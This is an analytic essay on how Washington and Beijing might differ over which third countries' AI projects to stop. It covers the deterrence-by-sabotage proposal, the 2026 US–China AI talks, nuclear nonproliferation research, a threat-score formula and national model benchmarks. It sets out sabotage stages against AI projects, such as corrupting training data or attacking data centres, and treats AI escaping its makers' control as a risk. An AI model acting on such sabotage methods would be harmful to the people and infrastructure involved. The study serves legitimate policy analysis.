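# How Washington and Beijing Would Differ over Which Other Countries' AI Projects Are Dangerous

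## What joint US–Chinese policing of AI would involve and what has been agreed

Joint policing of artificial intelligence (AI) means the United States and China acting together, or by agreement, to stop anyone else from building AI that they consider too dangerous. No such arrangement exists. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI lead towards one, since these two countries build the strongest systems and have the most power to hold others back. Washington and Beijing could both want fewer dangerous AI projects and still disagree about most individual cases, because each has partners that the other distrusts.

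The *frontier* is the level of the most capable AI systems at a given time. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI, which analysts measure in operations (FLOP) or in chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines *superintelligence* as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Since 2026 the US government has used the word for AI in general, so an American document about "SI" may concern ordinary chatbots as well as superhuman systems. A *third-party project* is an effort to build or host advanced AI that belongs to neither the United States nor China, and a *target list* is the set of such projects that the two powers agree to stop. They could name each project or write a rule that identifies them, such as a ceiling on compute.

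### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

One route to joint policing is deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, has worked this out in most detail with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They ask what a country should do when a rival races to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it gains an advantage they compare to the Conquistadors' over the Aztecs. Both outcomes threaten the other country, which therefore has reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and the rival, knowing this, has reason not to race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker can expect its own ruin. They think the AI superpowers are already in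 this position, without any treaty.

Sabotage can escalate in stages. Spies first read the developers' messages to learn what to target. Insiders or hackers then covertly disrupt the model's training by corrupting its data or making chips fail more often. This is hard to recognise as sabotage because training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons. The next stages are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues see little prospect of a good defence. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and blackmailed staff.

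The trigger matters most for third parties. On this account, a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk. Deterrence of this kind therefore needs no target list. The United States could sabotage a project that China tolerates, and China could do the same to a project under American protection. This also makes it dangerous, because a strike on a data centre in a partner's territory is hard to keep separate from a strike on the partner's patron (the great power that arms, supplies or protects it), whose chips and engineers may fill the site.

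Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make the standoff calmer. Rivals could publish their escalation ladders, so that nobody mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. They could also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help them tell a destabilising project from a data centre that merely serves customers. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch. But they developed the argument mainly for superpowers watching each other. Applying it to a third country would also require both powers to judge that country's project in the same way.

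Hendrycks and colleagues are more confident about common ground on terrorists. They treat limiting terrorists' AI capabilities as an interest of all nations and compare it to keeping fissile material out of terrorists' hands. States would track high-end chips much as they track enriched uranium, guard the files that make up a trained model, and have companies build in safeguards against misuse. For rival states they propose deterrence, reasoning that a threat can restrain a government's intentions, whereas terrorists are too unpredictable to deter and their capabilities have to be limited instead.

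A third country's government fits awkwardly between terrorist groups and the superpowers whose mutual fear holds the standoff together. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes leaving decisions with "more responsible states" and keeping large stocks of chips away from "rogue regimes", and gives North Korea as an example of a rogue state. Few in Washington would object to that example, but American and Chinese officials seem unlikely to sort the rest of the world into those two groups in the same way. They could disagree even about chip controls, which the paper presents as common ground. Its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China. An American official would call stopping those shipments proper enforcement, while a Chinese official would call it containment.

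### A halt that a third country can break

The other route begins with the United States and China agreeing to halt their own development of superintelligence, which they could do if both fear it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, proposes such a halt in a draft treaty. If only those two countries stopped, a third country that was two years behind and kept up its pace would catch up in two years and then take the lead. The United States and China would then face the same dangers as before, loss of control or domination, from the third country's AI. Each therefore has a reason to refuse the halt, or to leave it early, unless it trusts that somebody will stop the third country.

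Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would collapse sooner than that. They criticise a proposal for the great powers to pause once tests show a model to be dangerous, for instance because it can hack or act on its own. Militaries want those abilities, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that treaties without the threat of force behind them will not last. Their objection concerns cheating by the great powers themselves, but anyone who answers it with inspections and credible force must also say which third countries, if any, those would cover.

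How far Washington and Beijing could agree on a list of target projects depends a good deal on which danger each has in mind. An accident with a superintelligent system would threaten every country, whoever built it, so that risk gives both governments the same reason to stop a project in a friendly state as in a hostile one. If the concern is domination, a government may want to protect a project that would strengthen an ally, and its rival will want to stop the project for the same reason.

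### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments began serious talks about AI in 2026, when their leaders met three times. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the protocol is meant to keep "non-state bad actors" (groups other than governments, such as criminal gangs or terrorist organisations) from exploiting the strongest models. Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and said this lead was why Beijing was interested in the subject.

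China's confirmation, on 19 May, was less specific. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Unlike Bessent's version, Guo's phrase does not mention the most powerful models or an adversary, and a dialogue commits a government to less than a protocol does. In Washington, Semafor found that even people who saw value in such a channel were wary of trusting China, while sceptics feared it could backfire.

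By September the two governments were putting their understandings on AI in writing. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi's state visit to Washington (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), and after the visit both governments published lists of results. The seventh item on the Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), is about AI. It includes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November 2026, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has nearly the same sentences, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) sets the two versions side by side.

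The American and Chinese versions differ in small but meaningful ways. The American version uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and SI incidents, while the Chinese version uses AI throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the new term. The American deadline for the next exchange is "by November" and the Chinese one is "in November". Neither side defined an incident. If the two governments cannot agree on a name for the technology, they are probably some way from a shared definition of a dangerous project, although this disagreement seems to reflect Trump's taste more than policy.

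According to Foreign Minister Wang Yi, the leaders agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and thought their countries should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). The AI item in both lists omits this. The first phrase is the closest either government has come to describing joint action, but it doesn't specify whose misuse Wang meant. It could cover Bessent's non-state actors, a foreign government or, if Beijing chose to read it that way, American chip controls.

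It is unconfirmed whether officials held the November round of talks promised in the September lists. On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reported Bessent as saying that the dialogue was under way. Six days later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as pending, with the safety of advanced AI expected on the agenda. The leaders discussed AI at a separate meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

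In Shenzhen, the two countries' public positions were further apart than in September. Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders shared a commitment to minimum guardrails, and that Trump had talked with Xi about superintelligence without discussing what the word meant. It also reported that Washington had tightened limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

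A day later, Bessent reported the most specific result, telling the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", a narrower promise because it leaves out minor ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The reports of it rely on Bessent's account. Xi himself made a more general appeal in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control.

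The three-way meeting with Russia's President Vladimir Putin also took place on 19 November. It lasted 90 minutes and ended in a joint statement, according to *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026). Accounts of its subject differ. *Trump, Xi, Putin begin historic meeting with Ukraine war on agenda* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the leaders meant to discuss Ukraine and nuclear arms control, while *APEC Summit LIVE* (MK and Zahra H, 2026) listed Ukraine, Iran and AI. The results Russia announced concerned oil and gas production and the shared view that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin sit down for a rare 3-way meeting* (CBS News, 2026). These accounts are not enough to conclude that the three leaders agreed on anything about AI.

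### Third countries in the record

Other countries come into the AI talks mainly as places where American rules should apply. In May, Bessent said Washington would work from "US best practices, US values" and "then roll those out to the world", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. The quoted remarks don't cover what would happen to a country that declined those rules. They also fit poorly with Trump's rejection of global regulation six months later, unless he objects only to rules that bind the United States.

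It is also unclear whether the incident channel would cover other countries' projects. EconoTimes reported Bessent as saying that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving *its own* models. Public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An American official worried about a Russian laboratory, or a Chinese official worried about a data centre in the Gulf, might use the channel to raise the concern, but nothing announced so far provides for that.

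As far as public accounts of the talks from May to November show, the two governments have named no third-party AI project as dangerous. They have set no threshold of compute or capability above which a project would become a joint concern. Neither has promised to stop anyone, or to stand aside while the other does. American officials have named only one category of outsider, non-state actors. This is also the easiest case, because neither government has publicly claimed such a group as a partner.

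The same September documents show that the two governments can address a named third country. In the third item of the Chinese Ministry's list, the leaders agree that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that both governments' statements included this point. The sixth item describes joint enforcement in which Chinese and American police worked together on drug cases and arrested dozens of suspects in the two countries. Neither precedent applies easily to other countries' AI projects. The drug suspects were private individuals whom one police force or the other could arrest. With Iran, the leaders could appeal to a promise it had already made, but no third country has made a comparable promise about superintelligence.

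## How a government decides which foreign AI project threatens it

A government that learns of a foreign AI project has to judge how able the owner is to harm it and how likely the owner is to do so. Political scientists call this judgment *threat perception*. Most of what they know about it comes from decades of cases involving alliances and nuclear weapons. Those cases suggest that Washington and Beijing could agree about what is inside another country's data centre and still disagree about whether to stop the project.

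### Power, nearness and intentions

Stephen Walt argues that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. He names four sources of threat: a state's power, its nearness, its ability to attack, and what others believe it intends. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt (1988) compared this explanation with an older theory, that states ally against the strongest state, and with that theory's main competitor, that they side with the strongest. He found that his explanation better fit the alliances that Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan made.

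In Walt's account, a state's intentions explain a good deal about which countries ally against it. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, and American naval and air forces were far superior. Yet the American alliance grew until, by the late 1980s, it had more than three times the output of the Soviet one. If states simply joined forces against the strongest, more of them should have sided with Moscow. Walt reads the Second World War in the same way. The United States, Britain and Russia together outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1, but they united because they all believed that German aggression made the weaker country more dangerous. Walt concedes that a balance of threats would be hard to measure, but thinks the same is true of the balance of power.

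Officials can estimate some of this for an AI project from outside. They can get a rough idea of its power from its chips, electricity supply and published models, and some idea of what it could do in an attack by testing a released model. Nearness probably matters less than it does for armies, since an AI system can hack power grids from another continent. Officials can't observe intentions directly, and American and Chinese analysts would judge them in light of their own countries' different histories with nearly every other country.

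The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed, in New Paradigms Forum's paraphrase, that a large British nuclear arsenal threatens the United States far less than a handful of North Korean weapons, although the British weapons are no less destructive. Wendt belongs to a school that holds that states make friendship and enmity through their dealings with each other, and can therefore remake them. Walt treats intentions as one of four ingredients of threat, but Wendt's example suggests that they can outweigh the size of an arsenal.

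The example depends on an American point of view. It gives no reason to think China would rank the two arsenals in the same order, and a target list based on which countries are friendly with the United States would look arbitrary to Beijing.

### Why great powers oppose some friends' bombs

Washington has tried to stop allies as well as opponents from getting nuclear weapons. *Proliferating Security?*, a dissertation on American policy towards countries seeking nuclear weapons, describes how the United States pressed South Korea to give up its nuclear ambitions by threatening to abandon it militarily and denying it technology. Washington used military threats against China in the 1960s. American policy varied a lot from case to case, and whether a country was an ally or an opponent does not explain all of the variation. Bell and Anderson (2023) add that where the United States failed to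 prevent a country from getting the bomb, it tried to keep the arsenal small or out of public view.

*Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (Kroenig, 2009) concludes that the spread of nuclear weapons is worst for states that can project conventional military power over the country acquiring them, whether or not the two are friends. A country that could invade its neighbour loses that option, or at least has to think much harder about it, once the neighbour has a nuclear weapon. A country that could never have invaded loses little, and may even gain because the new weapon constrains stronger countries.

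In a separate article, Kroenig tested this idea, power-projection theory, against the more obvious political relationship theory, in which states oppose their enemies' nuclear weapons and worry less about their friends'. Under power-projection theory, states oppose nuclear weapons in any country where they could otherwise use force, and are less likely to resist, or more likely to help, a nuclear programme in a country they could not attack anyway. Kroenig compared both theories with how the great powers responded to the spread of nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. The evidence gave some support to both, but power-projection theory explained it significantly better.

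The result depends on what counts as projecting power. Kroenig's definition, quoted in Chappell's *Literature Review* (2021), requires a state to be able to fight a "full-scale, conventional, military, ground war" on the other state's territory, so being able to bomb it is not enough. Chappell objects that Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria from the air, which looks very much like power projection against a nuclear programme. A definition that leaves out air power could misclassify some of the most active opponents of nuclear spread.

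Chappell also objects that if every state able to invade feels threatened by a new nuclear programme, the United States should have felt threatened by Iraq's in 1981 and Syria's in 2007. Yet it did not think the danger warranted force in either case. Chappell argues that leaders react to how they perceive a country and its intentions, which is closer to Walt's view. These criticisms target Kroenig's general theory of who feels threatened, but they also weaken the test to the extent that it measures power projection in the same way. However, restraint in a few cases does not refute a claim about tendencies, and a government can oppose a programme in many ways without bombing it. Power projection still seems to better explain why Washington pressured South Korea, a country it was defending.

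If Kroenig's theory applies to AI, Washington would object to advanced AI in more places than Beijing would, including some friendly countries, because the United States can send forces to most parts of the world and China mainly to its own region. Beijing might quietly welcome a distant project that made American intervention harder. These differences would complicate joint policing. These predictions are inferences from nuclear history, and nobody has tested them on AI.

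According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Kroenig's book on nuclear exports argues that governments help other countries towards a bomb when doing so serves their foreign policy, since the sales are not very profitable. Selling AI chips is extremely profitable, so an exporting government has a commercial reason to tolerate projects it would reject if it considered only strategy, and it may tell its rival that these projects are harmless.

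### Which nuclear programmes governments attacked

Opposition can be as mild as a diplomatic protest. Joint policing might end in sabotage or air strikes, so it is more useful to know when governments have gone that far. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) statistically compares pairs of countries from 1941 to 2000 to find what distinguished those in which one attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the other's nuclear facilities.

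Violent conflict between the two countries stood out, with a coefficient that Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated at 2.845 (standard error 1.006). Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. The positive coefficient means that violent conflict goes with a higher chance of being a target, but its plausible range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

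The other main factor was the kind of government running the programme. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies including Australia, Britain, France and India had considered the bomb or built it. His explanation is that legislatures and courts restrain elected leaders, whereas outsiders find autocrats harder to predict. Whether two states had similar foreign policy interests also affected how threatened one felt by the other. Many practical considerations, such as a raid's chance of success and the likely harm to the attacker, were not statistically significant, even though leaders discussed them in individual cases.

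These attacks are rare, which limits what anyone can learn from them. *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* (Kaplow 2015) reused the data and counted 15 pairs of countries since 1957 in which one considered or carried out an attack on the other's nuclear facilities. Actual attacks took place in only 12 pair-years, where a pair-year is one pair of countries in one year. Kaplow compared these cases with all the other pairs in which the possible target had a nuclear weapons programme or a finished weapon, about 29,500 pair-years up to 2001. A country considered an attack in roughly one in a thousand pair-years.

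Kaplow was mainly interested in treaties, but the four models also include several factors that Walt, Kroenig and Fuhrmann consider important. Converting the coefficients into odds makes their relative sizes easier to compare.

| Factor | Change in the odds that a government considered or made an attack |
|---|---|
| The two countries are in armed conflict | About 70 to 105 times higher |
| They share a border | About 15 to 20 times higher |
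| Each further year the programme has run | 12 to 15 per cent higher |
| They vote more alike at the United Nations (one point on the index) | 63 to 78 per cent lower |
| The target has a nuclear-armed ally | About 75 per cent lower in one model, unclear in the other three |
| The would-be attacker is much stronger | Higher in one model, unclear in the other three |
| Both are democracies | No clear effect |

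Conflict and nearness fit Walt's list well. A large advantage in strength, the closest factor here to Kroenig's power projection, matters much less. Kroenig's and Kaplow's results may be compatible, since Kroenig was explaining opposition in general and Kaplow's figures concern attack, its most extreme form. A great power can use threats and export bans to press a friend to stop, but it is likely to consider bombing only an enemy.

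The very large figure for armed conflict partly reflects the war itself rather than how the attacker judged the nuclear programme. Countries already at war bomb many kinds of targets, and Fuhrmann describes Iraq's raids on an Iranian nuclear plant in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic targets.

Kaplow found that countries that had joined more of the agreements against nuclear spread were less likely to face a considered or actual attack if they later sought a weapon. Each additional point on Kaplow's score of support for those agreements was associated with about 45 per cent lower odds of facing one. The score is meant to infer what a country wants from its record of joining treaties. The effect disappears when Kaplow counts only attacks that took place, probably because there are so few of them. Still, the finding suggests that a country could make its AI project look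 less threatening by accepting inspections and limits before anyone suspects it.

Inspections would do less to reassure a rival. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 even though it was under international safeguards. Fuhrmann argues that a history of conflict leads governments to assume the worst about anything the other side builds.

American officials would find it natural to treat autocracies as more dangerous owners of advanced AI. Chinese officials could hardly accept that rule, because it would count against China too. If the two governments want a common standard, they will probably have to leave out whether a country is an autocracy, even though that is one of the factors that best describe past targets.

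### What is different about AI

A data centre's purpose, like a reactor's, is hard to determine from outside. A reactor can produce electricity or plutonium, and the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a system that attacks computer networks. Rival governments will therefore probably assume the worst about each other's AI projects, much as they do about nuclear ones.

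Nuclear cases are a weaker guide to when a government should act. Fuhrmann notes that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on one main facility, so a single raid could set them back, whereas Iran had spread its programme over many sites. An AI project depends on a large cluster of chips while it is training its model. Afterwards the model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can run copies elsewhere, so destroying the original data centre achieves very little. Governments that want to stop a project therefore have a strong reason to act before training ends, when they know least about what the model will be able to do and will rely heavily on their prior beliefs about its owner.

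Hosting makes it harder to say whose project it is. A nuclear arsenal usually belongs to one government, but a large AI cluster may stand in one country, use another's chips, and train models for a company from a third. The host's intentions matter, as do those of anyone who can log in or could seize the machines in a crisis. Even a project whose owner has no hostile plans can be threatening because of *leakage*, the passing of chips, models or know-how from a third party to a rival great power.

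Kroenig's reasoning also needs changing for AI, because it treats a nuclear weapon mainly as protection against invasion, which hurts the countries that might otherwise invade. An advanced AI system could also protect its owner, but if it were very good at cyberattacks or weapons design, it would help its owner attack too. Countries that could never have invaded the owner would then have reason to fear the system. More governments may also be able to interfere with a project, because the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe needs good hackers and a few well-placed insiders rather than an army.

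The largest difference is accident risk, the danger that an AI system escapes its makers' control. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. The reason is that Britain was not going to use its bomb against America, and a bomb does not act on its own. But a superintelligent system could escape from a British laboratory as well as from a Chinese one, and none of the theories above accounts for a threat from a well-meaning ally.

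### A simple formula for comparing two governments' judgments

A formula helps to separate the reasons for which two governments might agree or disagree. The one below is an illustration made for this comparison and does not come from any of the works discussed above. Suppose government *i* gives a project *p* a threat score

T = a + h × c + l

Here *a* is the harm that *i* expects from an accident, *c* is the harm that the capability the project gives its owner could do if used against *i*, and *h* is the probability that the owner would use it that way. The harm that *i* expects from whatever its main rival gains through leakage or an alliance with the owner is *l*. All the terms are zero or more. The government wants to stop the project if T is above some threshold.

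Walt's four sources fit in easily. Power and offensive capability raise *c*, and perceived intentions raise *h*. Nearness, where it still matters, affects how much of *c* can reach *i*. In Wendt's remark about the two arsenals, Britain has a high *c* and an *h* close to zero, while North Korea has a low *c* and a much higher *h*.

Now let the United States and China score the same project. An accident would hurt both, so assume for the moment that they use the same *a*. Assume also that they agree about *c*, which is partly a technical question. Subtracting one score from the other removes *a*:

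T(US) − T(China) = [h(US) − h(China)] × c + [l(US) − l(China)]

The remaining terms on the right-hand side depend on relationships between countries. If the project's owner is an American ally, h(US) is small and h(China) may be large. The leakage terms follow the same pattern, since each government worries about what the other would gain from the project. The pattern reverses if the owner is a Chinese partner.

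A larger *a* raises both governments' scores by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same but shrinks as a share of either score. If *a* alone is above both governments' thresholds, both want to stop the project whatever they think of its owner. When *a* is small, whether a project crosses a threshold depends mainly on hostility and leakage, and the governments disagree whenever one scores the project above its threshold and the other scores it below.

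As an AI project becomes more capable, two governments could both fear it more and still disagree more about how dangerous it is. Greater capability probably raises accident risk, *a*, because a stronger system is harder to control. But it also raises *c*, and the formula multiplies *c* by the difference in *h*, which widens the gap between the two governments' assessments. Whether they end up agreeing depends on whether accident risk passes their thresholds before the owner's advantage becomes the main concern.

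The formula leaves out the benefits of a friend's project, such as better intelligence or a customer for one's own chips. These would make a patron even more reluctant to stop it. The formula also treats *a* as independent of friendship, which is only partly right. The damage from an accident does not depend on who is friends with whom, but officials may assume that a friendly laboratory is more careful, and they are more likely to have seen its safety tests. If Washington and Beijing judge accident risk differently, *a* no longer cancels, and the gap also includes a(US) − a(China).

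### How seriously Washington and Beijing take accidents

Neither government has published anything like a value for *a*, so we have to infer their views of it from what they said and did in 2026. The best sign that both take accidents seriously is the September incident channel, because a government that thought only foreign AI was dangerous would have little reason to want a way to warn its rival about its own. If officials use the channel mainly for hacking cases or leaked models, though, it will be weak evidence that they fear losing control of AI.

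Chinese leaders have been more explicit about control in public. In Shenzhen, Xi called for human control of AI, which is close to saying that *a* matters. But his appeal committed China to nothing specific, and a country that is behind in a race has an interest in rules that slow the country ahead, whether or not it fears an accident. Officials in Washington who distrust Beijing would discount the appeal for these reasons.

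American officials in the same talks put other dangers first. Bessent worried about non-state actors misusing AI rather than about a system escaping its makers. Trump's rejection of global AI regulation fits a government that gives *h* and *l* more weight than *a*, although he could fear accidents and still distrust international rules. The latest limits on chip exports to China also fit, since they are a costly step aimed at what a rival might gain.

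The Shenzhen understanding on military AI lies somewhere in between. It could equally reflect a fear that automated systems will act in ways nobody intended or the older worry that a machine's mistake might start a war between the two countries. The second danger comes from the AI that each country deploys against the other and has little to do with third parties.

On this evidence, both governments probably give accident risk some weight, and Beijing says so more openly, but each government's view of who owns a project seems to matter more to it. Stronger evidence of concern about accidents would be a government slowing one of its own projects, or pressing a close partner to stop one, because the system might escape control.

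## How close other countries' AI projects are to the frontier

France and South Korea have the strongest publicly tested AI models outside the United States and China, and both are some way behind the leaders. France is probably about a year behind the best American models, though the gap could be several months shorter or longer. Russia and Iran, which American officials more often describe as threats, rank lower. These comparisons cover only home-built models, but a country can also get advanced AI by hosting someone else's data centre or downloading someone else's model.

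### Building, hosting and adapting

To build a model from scratch, a developer runs trillions of words through thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, then refines the model with further training. This takes money and a team of specialists, who learn how to build the next model by doing it.

A country needs land, electricity and chips to host AI data centres, but it doesn't need to know how to train models. The Gulf has the clearest examples. Under plans from May 2025, the Emirati company G42 was to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle were to run it on chips from Nvidia, also American. In the same month Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, announced plans for up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia-based capacity over five years. These are only plans, and working capacity can arrive years late or not at all. If the Abu Dhabi plan goes ahead,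 the Emirates will have enough chips in the country to train a very advanced model, but American companies will decide how those chips are used.

Adapting an existing model is the cheapest of the three approaches. A developer downloads an *open-weight* model, one whose files anyone can copy, and trains it a little further. Dataconomy (2025) describes how the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi made K2 Think this way from Qwen 2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the expensive work had already taken place in China before the university began. It first trained the model on long worked examples of reasoning, then rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a computer could check.

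The next version shows how hard it is to keep these categories separate. According to MBZUAI (2026), K2 Think V2 has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and is built on the university's own base model. The K2 Think line had therefore moved from a Chinese base model to a home-built one within five months, under nearly the same name. The university announced V2 jointly with G42 and Cerebras, an American chip company, so even a model that its makers call fully sovereign had a foreign partner.

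A government that only wants capable AI can do better by adapting a downloadable model than by building its own. Qwen 3.8 27B, a downloadable Chinese model, scored 52 in August 2026 on the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from the company Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026). South Korea's best home-built model scored 47 that month. The Chinese model has only 27 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single high-end chip, while the Korean one has 314 billion.

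Governments build anyway because they don't want to depend on somebody else's decisions. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) argue in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government can cut off access to frontier models. Downloading a model solves part of this problem because its maker can't take it back, but the maker can decline to release the next one. South Korea has responded with a national contest among its developers. Kan and colleagues report that the contest eliminated what they consider the best open model from outside China, so state support doesn't always go to the strongest project.

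### How the home-built models score

The Intelligence Index is the most convenient measure because it covers developers in many countries. The current version combines nine tests, which cover areas including office work, programming, physics problems and factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists a score of 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists 26 for Mistral Large 4, from France. Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4* lists 14 for South Korean company Upstage's Solar Pro 4, below the median of 21 for comparable models. The French and Chinese scores come from different releases of the index, which appear to differ only in the edition of one programming test.

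Scores from older versions of the tests are not comparable with these. Solar Pro 4 scored 42 points in August, when Artificial Analysis published *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026). By November its score had fallen by two-thirds because the tests had become harder. Comparing its August score with Mistral's December score would put South Korea well ahead of France, when France is probably ahead.

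The August results are still useful for ranking countries at that time. Money Today (2026) reported that Motif 3, from the Korean company Motif Technology, scored 47 and Solar Pro 4 scored 42, the two highest results outside the United States and China. Any other country's model that Artificial Analysis had tested by then therefore scored 42 or less. Where a country has no individual score, the table uses that ceiling and names a well-known local model, which may not be the country's strongest.

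| Country | Home-built model | Score on the Intelligence Index | Main roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 (current version) | Building |
| South Korea | Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 | 47 and 42 (August version); Solar Pro 4 has 14 on the current one | Building |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think V2 | 11 (an earlier version) | Building, hosting and adapting |
| Japan | PLaMo, by Preferred Networks | 42 at most in August, if tested | Building |
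| India | Models by Sarvam AI | 42 at most in August, if tested | Building |
| Israel | Jamba, by AI21 Labs | 42 at most in August, if tested | Building |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM, by Humain | 42 at most in August, if tested | Hosting and building |
| Russia | GigaChat, by the bank Sber | 42 at most in August, if tested | Building |
| Iran | None prominent | None | Adapting |

Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* puts the Emirati model's score of 11 well above the median of 8 for open models of similar size. The model has no score on the current version of Artificial Analysis' index because there is no public service through which to test it, according to the company's *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Think V2*. It may not be the country's best model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* describes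 an index of national AI efforts that credits the Emirates' position to a different model, Falcon H1, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

According to the same index, South Korea, Japan and India lead the Asia-Pacific region in home-grown AI, and Iran relies mainly on adapted open-source models. Elsewhere in the Middle East, Qatar expects to release a third version of its Fanar model and Iraq is developing a state-backed one, while Kuwait, Jordan and Bahrain are still planning. Most of these projects are far from capable enough to worry a great power.

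Counting a country's models is a weaker test than scoring them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts "notable" models by country, using a list that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand, and warns that the list is not a census. The totals depend heavily on the compilers' judgement. After the report came out, Stanford agreed to raise South Korea's total from five models to eight, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. Five of the eight came from a single government programme.

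The rankings can also change quickly. Mistral's previous best model, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the same version where Large 4 scores 26. Upstage went from 14 to 42 on the August version with one new release. A target list based on capability would need frequent updating, because a project that looked harmless in spring could be near the top by autumn.

### The gap in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a difference in benchmark scores. It is usually measured by how much earlier a leading model first reached the same score. Epoch AI measured China's lag this way, using its own index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every frontier model was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

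Epoch's data also allow a rough but dated estimate for France. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 points. The American frontier had passed that level in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-mini, which put France eight months behind. But Epoch's uncertainty range for the Mistral model runs from 125 to 136 points. At the bottom of that range, it would have matched GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the lag would be 26 months.

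The best available estimate for late 2026 combines two gaps, one of which is France's lag behind China. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July, and Artificial Analysis later gave it 44 points on its index. A preview of the French model Mistral Large 4 got 38, and the finished model scores only one point more than the preview on the current version of the index. If the scores of 44 and 38 come from the same version, they would put France at least four and a half months behind China in early December.

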